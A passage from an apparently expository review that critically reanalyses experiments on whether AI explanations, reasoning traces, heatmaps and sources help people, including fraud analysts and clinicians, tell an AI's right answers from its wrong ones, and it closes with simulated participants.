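People who saw only the answer did worse than chance, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 4.6. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase both appropriate reliance and overreliance. That fits the results, but people still got slightly more questions right with explanations than without.

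Sources were the only addition that made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

People also rated how well each response justified its answer. When responses had no sources, explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 out of 7 and explanations of wrong answers averaged 5.51, so the ratings did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

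The sources were real and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked still accepted its answer more often than not, but they got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources and didn't click. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil began with "yes" and then gave the country's population as 213 million, roughly half of the continent's 430 million or so. People agreed with 69.7% of the answers that came with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. This comparison rests on three questions that were not chosen at random, and people might have doubted those answers anyway. More strikingly, most people accepted an answer even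 when the figures beside it showed that it was wrong.

Before this experiment, the researchers had 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine of them at least sometimes took its explanations as accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected that idea. Whether an explanation is such an account hardly matters for the Brazil question, since a reader can do the division either way.

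### Longer and more persuasive text

People may judge an explanation partly by its length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people a model's answers and explanations and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence (the probability it assigned to each answer), which participants couldn't see.

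People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy when they read ordinary explanations. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low. The models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right, so someone who expected their usual accuracy would have guessed too high.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's confidence, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So the model's confidence was a useful guide to its reliability, but its ordinary explanations didn't convey it.

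In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction. Three-quarters also saw an explanation written to be neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

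People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, but extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because they sounded exaggerated. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = .44). The researchers had predicted that more persuasive text would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately, but they found little support for either prediction.

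GPT-4o was right about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, so following it more often should have raised accuracy if people had chosen the extra cases at random. Marusich and colleagues later found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, but they had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. Unlike a loan officer, participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which may have limited the harm.

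### Puzzles and law school questions

Cohen and colleagues found in three experiments that written explanations gave people little help on one kind of problem and a lot on another.

The first two experiments used visual puzzles, in which people work out which panel is missing from a three-by-three grid. In the first, 27 people answered on their own, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence barely changed when people saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation. These averages combine text written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with heatmaps, so they don't measure the effect of the text alone.

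The other two experiments compared separate groups of 20. One had 100 participants and used the puzzles, and the other had 80 and used LSAT questions. Each person solved ten problems, and the AI's answer was right on six. The table shows how many problems people got right.

| What people saw | Puzzles | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% | not tested |
| AI's answer | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 57.0% | 72.5% |
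| Answer and expert's explanation | not tested | 55.5% |
| Answer and heatmap | 55.0% | not tested |
| Answer and probability of each option | 60.5% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people who read the model's explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors (13 of 80), compared with 37.5% (30 of 80) for people who saw probabilities. Each group had 20 people, and each person saw four wrong answers. The paper's test of error recovery was not significant (*p* = .055). Each group also had its own set of ten puzzles, and the AI's answers came from different models, so the mistakes may have been harder to spot in the group that read explanations.

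An earlier version of the paper, titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, reported the differences in recovery as highly significant, but it gave the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, probably by mistake. It also concluded that ratings such as trust and clarity predict performance poorly, although in both experiments the group with the highest accuracy also gave the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust.

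On the LSAT questions, explanations by GPT-5 raised accuracy by 24 points, and the group that saw them was the only one to beat the AI's own 60%. It did significantly better than every other group (*p* < .001), even with only 20 people per group. People accepted more of the AI's right answers (89.2%, up from 62.5%) and recovered from more of its errors (47.5%, up from 27.5%). The test of recovery again has the same statistic as the test of accuracy, so the improvement in recovery is less certain than the improvement in accepting right answers.

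The most accurate method on the puzzles used no explanations. The AI would decide every puzzle on which its first choice led its second by more than 10 percentage points, and people who saw probabilities would decide the rest. The researchers calculated from that group's answers that this method would have got 69.5% of the puzzles right.

### Exam problems too hard to check

Palod and colleagues wanted to know how explanations affect people who can't solve a problem themselves. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each person saw eight of these problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and judged whether each answer was right. There were five groups of 25:

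- One saw only the answer.
- One also saw R1's full reasoning trace.
- One saw a summary of the trace, written by GPT-4o mini.
- One saw an argument that the answer was right, written by another model, DeepSeek-V3.
- One saw DeepSeek-V3's arguments both for and against the answer.

The researchers' main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

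Since half of the answers were wrong, anyone who accepted everything or guessed at random would score about 50%.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
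| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points compared with no explanation, and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. The gap between the two rates was 21 points with traces, about the same as with two-sided arguments, and 6 points with no explanation. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

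The paper also gives slightly different figures for accuracy and for recall, which is the share of right answers accepted. When half the answers are wrong,

acceptance of wrong answers = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

By this formula, acceptance of wrong answers is 53% with no explanation, 58% with a one-sided argument, 55% with a trace and 47% with two-sided arguments. Traces would then increase acceptance by 2 points, still far less than 15.

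The statistical tests compare each group only with the one that saw two-sided arguments. People made significantly fewer correct judgments with no explanation than with two-sided arguments (*p* = .032), and they accepted significantly more wrong answers after a one-sided argument than after a two-sided one (*p* = .017). Two-sided arguments were not significantly better than traces, either for overall accuracy (*p* = .933) or for acceptance of wrong answers (*p* = .139). None of the tests compares traces with no explanation. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so traces could have raised or lowered acceptance of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points without the experiment reliably detecting the change.

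There is fairly good evidence for preferring two-sided arguments to one-sided ones, but only weak evidence against traces. Among people who said they couldn't solve a problem, false trust was lowest with traces (43.9%, compared with 45.9% with two-sided arguments and 54.3% with no explanation).

The researchers also asked whether the text had helped people understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and only 56.5% of the traces. But the arguments couldn't be an account of how R1 had reached its answers, because DeepSeek-V3 had written them to defend those answers. The traces did come from R1, though there are doubts about their faithfulness.

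People relied heavily on whether a trace made sense to them. They accepted 86.7% of the AI's answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. Finding a trace helpful was a real but weak sign that the answer was correct. Based on calculations from the paper's figures, the AI was wrong about 45% of the time when people found the trace helpful and 56% when they didn't.

### Finding the mistake in a trace

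In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether the format of a model's reasoning affects how easily people find mistakes in it. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, kept the problems it got right in all six, and planted a single error in some of the solutions. Fifty participants recruited in university classes looked for errors, and reporting one in a solution that had none counted as a false alarm.

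| Format | Favourite of | False alarms | Found the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 people | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Step by step | 11 | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common of several attempts | 0 | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 11 | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Template from earlier problems | 7 | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but are better at checking plain step-by-step reasoning. The claim about checking is plausible, at least for finding errors. The claim about preference is based on 13 people preferring the plan and 11 preferring the plain steps, which is hardly a difference. People judged the formats fairly well when the question was more specific. They most often chose plain steps as the format that made errors easiest to detect, and error detection was in fact best with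 that format.

The false alarm rates are based on very few responses. Each person judged each format once in this task, so 19.2% must be 5 false alarms out of 26, and 7.7% can be at most 3. The comparison of planted errors isn't entirely fair either, because the researchers planted errors in the factual problems for only two of the formats.

Finding a planted error in a short solution is also easier than judging R1's exam answers. The participants in this experiment could redo the arithmetic and use the steps to see where to look. A reasoning trace several pages long, with false starts and corrections, may be much harder to check even when every step is simple.

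### Why the results differ

Some of these explanations gave people something they could check. The answer to an LSAT question follows from a short passage, so a reader can compare the explanation with the passage. Comparing a paragraph about shapes with a grid of pictures is harder. Cohen and colleagues explain their opposite results in roughly this way. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, readers could confirm that a student had missed two classes, but not that he would pass. These results fit Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they make answers easier to verify.

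The exam problems fit it less well. Most people who saw them couldn't solve them, yet judged the answers somewhat better when they were shown traces or two-sided arguments. They may have checked individual steps, or just noticed when the text seemed muddled.

The experiments also differed in whether the text argued for a single answer. Cohen and colleagues asked Claude to explain only the best option for the puzzles, but they asked GPT-5 to write a sentence or two about each of the four options for the LSAT questions. LSAT readers could therefore still see a reasonable account of the right answer when the AI chose a wrong one. This might explain the better LSAT results just as well as the difference between words and pictures does. To separate the two effects, researchers would need another group that saw only GPT-5's explanation of its chosen answer.

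Showing people more than one side isn't always enough to help them judge an answer. On the LSAT questions, Bansal and colleagues' arguments for two answers didn't significantly improve accuracy, perhaps because both had the same tone and the weaker one didn't look weaker. In one of Palod and colleagues' examples, by contrast, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer mostly listed mistakes that someone might have made. A reader who couldn't do the integral could still notice that the text didn't identify an actual mistake.

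Finally, the AI's error rate affects which explanation looks best. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.5 points and with wrong answers by 8.7. This lowered accuracy because the AI was right only half the time, but the same changes would raise accuracy if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time. In the puzzle experiment, where the AI was right 60% of the time, people did better with probabilities than with written explanations. With the same acceptance and recovery rates, they would do better with written explanations if the AI were right more than about 72% of the time.

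People would probably behave somewhat differently with a better AI, so these thresholds are rough. They also give every mistake equal weight. A bank can lose far more on a loan that defaults than it earns on one the borrower repays, so it might prefer whichever explanation helps its officers catch more bad advice, even if they make more mistakes overall.

These experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5, all much weaker than the best models at the end of 2026. Marusich and colleagues compared their explanations with text from newer models and expect broadly similar results, but didn't test the newer text on people. Today's models rarely get questions like the one about Brazil wrong, so an experiment in which half the answers are wrong exaggerates how often people encounter mistakes. The remaining mistakes will tend to be on harder problems,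 where readers are less able to check the answer. In that respect, the exam problems are probably closer than the trivia questions to what people now face.

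## Studies with professionals doing their own work

A fraud analyst or a radiologist already knows a lot about the cases she decides, so she may recognise a bad reason that would fool an online participant, or learn nothing new from a good one. She usually has a queue of cases, and even ten seconds spent reading an explanation leaves less time for the rest. Some of her mistakes are also far more serious than others.

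Doshi-Velez and Kim considered tests with professionals doing their own work the most demanding kind. These tests are hard to arrange, so small samples are common. Chen and Talwalkar (2023) recall in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* that the analysts in one of their group's studies had to take time from their regular work to participate.

### Three fraud analysts

Feedzai, a Portuguese company, uses a model to score online purchases for their risk of fraud. The software automatically approves low-risk orders and rejects high-risk ones, and analysts review those in between. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested whether explanations of the score help the analysts. Three professional analysts reviewed 1,300 past orders from this middle range, selected so that half were fraudulent.

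The analysts first judged 200 orders from the order details alone, then another 200 with the model's score as well. For the remaining 900, they also saw an explanation from one of three feature attribution methods, LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (300 orders each). Each explanation listed the six features that had moved the score most, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away from it.

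With the order details alone, the analysts were right 62.0% of the time and took 59.5 seconds per order. Adding the score cut the time to 44.6 seconds but lowered accuracy to 51.0%, about what they would have got by approving every order. When the analysts also saw explanations, accuracy was between 56.5% and 59.7%, so the explanations seemed to restore part of the accuracy lost with the score.

The evidence for the second half of that claim was weak. None of the explanations differed significantly from the score alone, and the drop in accuracy with the score was significant only at a lenient threshold of .10 (*p* = .08).

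### Changing the test to match the job

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and orders they hadn't seen before. They made several changes:

- 15% of the orders were fraudulent, as in the analysts' real work.
- Analysts could escalate an order to a senior colleague, as they can at work.
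- Each condition had 500 orders.
- Two new control conditions showed explanations made of random features, or of irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an IP address.
- The main measure of correct decisions was money.

The last change matters because the two kinds of mistake have very different costs. Suppose a customer places a genuine $100 order. The researchers estimated that she would spend another $300 in later years, so approving the order is worth $400. If the analyst blocks it, there is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later purchases, for an expected loss of $80. Approving a fraudulent $100 order counts as a loss of $300, which includes penalties from card companies and the risk of attracting more fraud. The measure, percent dollar regret, is then

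regret = (0.8 × value of genuine orders blocked + 3 × value of fraudulent orders approved) / (4 × value of all genuine orders)

Take 100 orders of $100, of which 15 are fraudulent. An analyst who approves everything is right 85% of the time and loses $4,500 of a possible $34,000, or 13.2%. A suspicious colleague who catches all 15 frauds but also blocks 20 genuine orders is right only 80% of the time, but she loses $1,600, or 4.7%. (The researchers chose these weights after the experiment, partly by asking the analysts, so the exact figures are rough.)

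The time per order includes a ten-minute penalty for each escalated order. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the time without that penalty.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Regret | Time per order | Escalated | Time without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 5.9% | 44 s |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 2.2% | 38 s |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 3.2% | 48 s |
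| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 2.8% | 49 s |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 2.6% | 42 s |
| With random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 1.2% | 49 s |
| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 1.6% | 53 s |

This time, analysts were faster and more accurate with the score. Regret barely changed, because the accuracy gain came mostly from blocking fewer genuine orders, and analysts caught no more fraud. About 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from escalating fewer orders. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or regret, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower.

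Amarasinghe and colleagues stress the choice of measure, which did change the conclusion about the score. It can't be the reason the conclusion about explanations changed, because accuracy alone would have led to the same conclusion. Accuracy with real explanations was within 1.3 points of accuracy with the score alone. The fraud rate is a more likely reason. Analysts who expect little fraud will approve too many orders when half are fraudulent, and in the first experiment they caught only 36% of the fraud even without the score. Chance may also have contributed, since the low accuracy with the score in the first experiment came from only 200 orders. On the few orders that all three analysts reviewed in that condition, they agreed no better than chance (a kappa of −.02). The researchers changed everything at once, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

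The second experiment also does not prove that the explanations were harmless. Each condition contained about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with the real explanations, so they missed roughly seven or eight more frauds per condition with the explanations. That difference could be due to chance, but it is in the wrong direction for a tool meant to catch fraud.

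The analysts noticed that something was wrong with the random and irrelevant explanations used as controls, and rated the available information lower than when they had only the order details, but they decided about as well as with real explanations. In the Social Security experiment, by contrast, satisfaction ratings were similar but performance differed. The analysts were sure of their decisions more often with real explanations (27% to 36% of the time, compared with 24% for the score alone), but their decisions were no better.

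### Bones, body fat and pneumonia

Doctors know which parts of a chest X-ray are relevant to pneumonia, whereas a fraud analyst may not know which of a hundred features should matter. Doctors should therefore be well placed to catch a model that relies on other parts of the image. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 *JAMA* experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

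The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, describes the design. Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and an X-ray, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The first two cases came without AI, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps showing what the model had used.

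Some of the models were reasonably accurate, and the researchers had deliberately biased others. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Another tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients. Its heatmap highlighted body fat, one of the researchers told Axios for *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

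Without AI, participants were right 73% of the time. The table shows how that changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps restored only about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the biased models, and that improvement was not statistically significant. Jabbour, quoted in The Hospitalist, was surprised because the team had made the flaw obvious by having the heatmaps highlight only areas unrelated to the disease.

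Adebayo and colleagues' participants did rate a flawed dog classifier slightly lower when they saw heatmaps, but they were judging the model, while the clinicians were judging patients. To benefit from the heatmap, a clinician had to stop thinking about the patient, work out what a bright patch over the spine implied about the software, and discount a prediction she might already have accepted. Medical knowledge helps with only part of that. The clinicians also encountered the models in just six cases, so they had little chance to notice that a model was diagnosing pneumonia in every elderly patient.

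### Marking the bleed

A different kind of image explanation was more successful in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024). In the trial, since published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, 125 participants from ten countries looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. Everyone read every scan three times, in separate sessions and in random order: without AI, with the AI's answer, and with the answer plus annotations on the scan. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists, the rest were other doctors and trainees, and the AI was right in 80% of cases.

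The annotations reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. When the annotated advice was correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). For a reader who is right 80% of the time without AI, that would raise accuracy to about 88%. But the odds ratio combines the effects of the advice and the annotations and leaves out cases where the AI was wrong, so it doesn't measure the benefit of explaining the advice.

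Gaube and colleagues also conclude that ignoring good advice did more harm than following bad advice. This result depends partly on the AI's accuracy, since each reader had 40 chances to ignore good advice and only 10 to follow bad advice. *Calibrating Reliance*, a study of AI advice that did not focus on explanations, tested more than 300 medical professionals on six diagnostic tasks and also found that ignoring the AI was the more common problem.

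Unlike a heatmap over the spine, an annotation on a brain scan marks evidence about the patient, so a radiologist can look at the marked spot and decide whether she sees blood. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. Checking still takes time, however, and readers were not significantly faster with correct annotated advice than without AI (a difference of 1.8 seconds, *p* = .071).

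The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which adding a heatmap to an AI's prediction did not significantly improve neurosurgeons' accuracy. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. The last increase amounts to about seven more correct readings out of 875.

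### Reasons in words

Doctors may find it easier to judge a written argument than a heatmap. In Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues' *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone. The other three had help from GPT-4 in the form of a standard answer, five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

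Accuracy was higher than in the group that worked alone by 5.0 percentage points with standard answers, 2.5 points with lists and 12.2 points with step-by-step reasoning. Only the last of these differences was significant. Accuracy was also 7.2 points higher with step-by-step reasoning than with standard answers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists accepted 30.4% of the model's wrong diagnoses when these came with step-by-step reasoning. With standard answers they accepted 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the brief explanation was correct. These figures don't show that the reasoning helped radiologists to spot and correct the model's errors, as the paper concludes. Radiologists did clearly worse when the model listed possible diagnoses, following its first choice in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

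The accuracy of the advice also differed between groups. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave standard answers, and one extra correct case could account for up to 5 points. Step-by-step reasoning still did better when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. When they kept only the cases on which the model was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. That comparison isn't conclusive, because it has less data and drops the cases where the format made the most difference, but the 7.2 points probably overstate how much the explanation helped.

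Expertise might also protect people from persuasive text. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors on photographs of skin conditions. They compared an AI's prediction alone with predictions explained by heatmaps, similar images or text from a language model. The lay people had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Here is how their accuracy changed when they saw the AI's advice:

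| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written by language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations increased both the benefit when the AI was right and the harm when it was wrong. The AI was right on 10 of every 12 photographs, so lay people still benefited on average.

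The doctors had a harder task, naming the condition without a list of options. They got 11.5% right on their own and about 33% with the AI. Written explanations helped them least (a gain of 17.7 points, against 25.8 for the prediction alone), though that difference was not significant. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that the doctors resisted it.

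But the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, so their accuracy could not fall much. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without lowering her score. The researchers' other measure has a similar problem. It counts people as deferential if they got wrong every case that the AI got wrong, usually two or three cases. At the doctors' unaided accuracy, someone who ignored the AI completely would have had roughly a 70% to 78% chance of meeting that definition.

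The researchers also gave the harder task to 320 medical students, who were deferential more often than the doctors. This is a fairer comparison than the one with lay people, but knowing less dermatology would also make students score as more deferential. Expertise may well protect people, and AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that a Korean team with ten readers reached a similar view. To test this properly, researchers would need to give experts cases they can usually solve and record how often they switch to the AI's wrong answer.

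### Beyond a few hours of testing

Only studies with people who do the job can show whether an explanation adds to what they already know or is worth the time it takes. Studies with online participants could not have shown that the score made analysts escalate fewer orders, or that people trained to read X-rays would accept a diagnosis based on bone density.

Studying professionals doesn't make up for a missing comparison, however. Amarasinghe and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment in which five anaesthetists predicted low blood oxygen better with a model and its explanations than with no model. Nobody saw the model's predictions without explanations, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, which makes overreliance impossible to detect.

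The samples are also narrow. Both fraud experiments used the same three analysts, the only ones available, and orders from a single shop. The researchers randomly assigned orders rather than people to conditions, so the results describe how these three worked. All three real explanation methods produced a short list of features. A counterfactual or a similar past fraud might have done better. The analysts wanted to know whether an explanation matched their team's past decisions and how accurate it had been on earlier orders.

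Every analyst saw the conditions in much the same sequence, from order details to score to explanations, so practice could have affected the comparison. The analysts were faster with random features than with SHAP, which leads Amarasinghe and colleagues to suspect that they had learned to ignore the explanations by the end. But the two times are almost equal without the escalation penalty, so the analysts seem to have spent about as long on each order with random features and escalated fewer orders.

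One analyst said the experiment, although it used real orders, was less stressful than the job because there were fewer orders to get through. At work, managers change the priorities at busy times such as Black Friday, and analysts hear about their mistakes. The clinicians' task also differed from their normal work, because they were answering questions about patients they would never treat.

People's use of explanations could change a lot over several months. One analyst stopped reading explanations that made no sense, and could end up ignoring a useful warning. Another checked each explanation against the order but expected to get faster as trust grew, and could stop checking before the model started to fail. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest giving analysts a training period and a performance review with each kind of explanation before measuring anything. Such an experiment would need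 a comparison group that gets the same training and review with the score alone, since feedback on their mistakes would probably improve analysts' decisions even without explanations.

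## Language models and cognitive models in place of participants

Three analysts had to review 3,500 orders to compare seven versions of a fraud-review screen, and each further version would have added another 500. Tests with lay people are cheaper, but Bin Rawshan and colleagues still paid 340 people £7 each, or about £2,400, for their experiment on weights and decision trees. They excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check.

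Software is faster than human participants and can cover far more conditions. In their February 2026 study, Mayne and colleagues had five language models predict the answers of 18 other models on 7,000 pairs of questions, with and without explanations. The five models made about 1.26 million predictions, 900 times as many as Hong and Roth's 28 volunteers. Developers can also rerun an automated test whenever they adjust a setting, which would be impractical with people.

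Researchers replace human participants in three ways. They train an agent on the questions participants would answer, ask a language model those questions, or build a simulation of human reasoning and fit it to people's answers.

### Agents that learn from explanations

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) used a method they call SimEvals, which trains agents to screen explanations before an experiment with people. Each agent is an ordinary machine-learning model that receives what a participant would see, such as a person's record and a LIME explanation, and learns from examples with known answers. The researchers train a separate agent for each kind of explanation and compare the agents' accuracy on new examples.

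They tried this with three tasks for the agent: predicting a model's output, judging whether raising one feature would raise it, and detecting a flaw in the training data. The flaw was that the average age of 38 had replaced the real age of some high earners. The human results for the first task come from Hase and Bansal. For the other two, the researchers recruited 20 people per group. The agents' figures are for the largest amount of data tested. GAM is a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

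| Task | Explanation | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Judge the effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect the data flaw | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
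| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The explanations that helped agents most also helped people most, although agents were far more accurate than people. The researchers intend SimEvals to inform experiments with people, not replace them, and warn against using an agent's accuracy to predict human accuracy.

The first comparison is weaker than it looks. The agents saw an explanation of the output they were predicting. Hase and Bansal withheld that explanation from people because it can give the answer away. The human figures also seem to combine Hase and Bansal's forward and counterfactual tests. With only three conditions, a random order would match the human one one time in six.

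In the second task, people who saw SHAP scores did worse than chance, with a 95% confidence interval that ends below 50%. They may have assumed that a positive score for a feature means that raising it would raise the output, which isn't true of SHAP. The agents had no such assumption to unlearn. (The difference between SHAP and no explanation was not statistically significant, so this is only a possible reading.)

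An agent's failure is therefore more informative than its success. If an agent can't find the answer after a thousand examples, the explanation may not contain it, though people may be able to fill the gap with knowledge the agent lacks. The agents detected the data flaw poorly from one record at a time but almost perfectly from 100 or more, so Chen and colleagues showed people scatter plots of 1,000 records.

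### Simulating how people reason

People forget things, take shortcuts and get tired of arithmetic. CoXAM, the simulation that Bin Rawshan and colleagues published in February 2026, includes some of these limits. It has seven strategies taken from interviews with students, such as multiplying values by weights, following a decision tree from memory, and repeating whatever change worked last time. The simulated person can recall a fact more easily after using it often or recently, and chooses a strategy by its value:

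value = chance of a correct answer − γ × expected time

The parameter γ measures how much the person minds spending time. In the wine task, estimating each feature's influence was slightly more accurate than following the tree, but took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.1. Simulated people who had seen both kinds of explanation mostly followed the tree.

CoXAM fits group averages well. Across 12 conditions, its accuracy correlated with people's at .91 for forward simulation, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. For counterfactual simulation, the correlation was .72 and the typical error was 5.5 percentage points.

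CoXAM fits individual choices much less well. The paper measures this by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the simulation gives more probability to the answers people chose. A coin toss would score 27.7 (40 × ln 2) on each person's 40 forward answers. CoXAM scored 18.9 to 21.5, which means it gave the chosen answers a probability of about 58% to 62% (geometric mean). It beat all the alternatives on this measure, but several of them did worse than a coin toss.

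The researchers also tuned three parameters for each person on those same 40 answers. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this by adding a penalty for each tuned parameter. By that measure, a simple decision tree did better than CoXAM in one of the six forward comparisons. The published BIC figures for counterfactual simulation omit this penalty. If it were included, in four of six comparisons CoXAM would do worse than a rule that picks features in proportion to their overall importance.

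Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, took a similar approach to bars that show how much each feature mattered. Twenty students described their strategies, and 335 people online then predicted a model's outputs. Some people added up the bars, while others looked for a similar past case. CoAX represents the second strategy with a similarity score for each remembered case:

similarity = *e*^(−α × distance) / √(time since seeing it)

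Distance is how much the two cases differ, and α sets how sharply similarity falls as distance grows. The probability of an answer is the total similarity of the remembered cases with that answer, divided by the total similarity of all remembered cases.

The group accuracy of CoAX's virtual participants correlated with that of real participants at .988, but a close match was likely because the researchers had fitted the virtual participants' mix of strategies and parameter settings to the real participants. CoAX gave people's individual choices an average probability of about 63% with no explanation, 68% with bars showing only importance, and 73% with bars that also showed direction.

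That was the best likelihood of any method in the comparison. After the penalty for parameters, however, two standard machine-learning methods beat CoAX when the bars showed direction (BICs of 21.3 and 22.3, against 25.7; lower is better). A coin toss would score 25.0, slightly better than CoAX. BIC's penalty is heavy when each session has only 18 answers, but these results give little reason to trust CoAX as a stand-in for a particular person.

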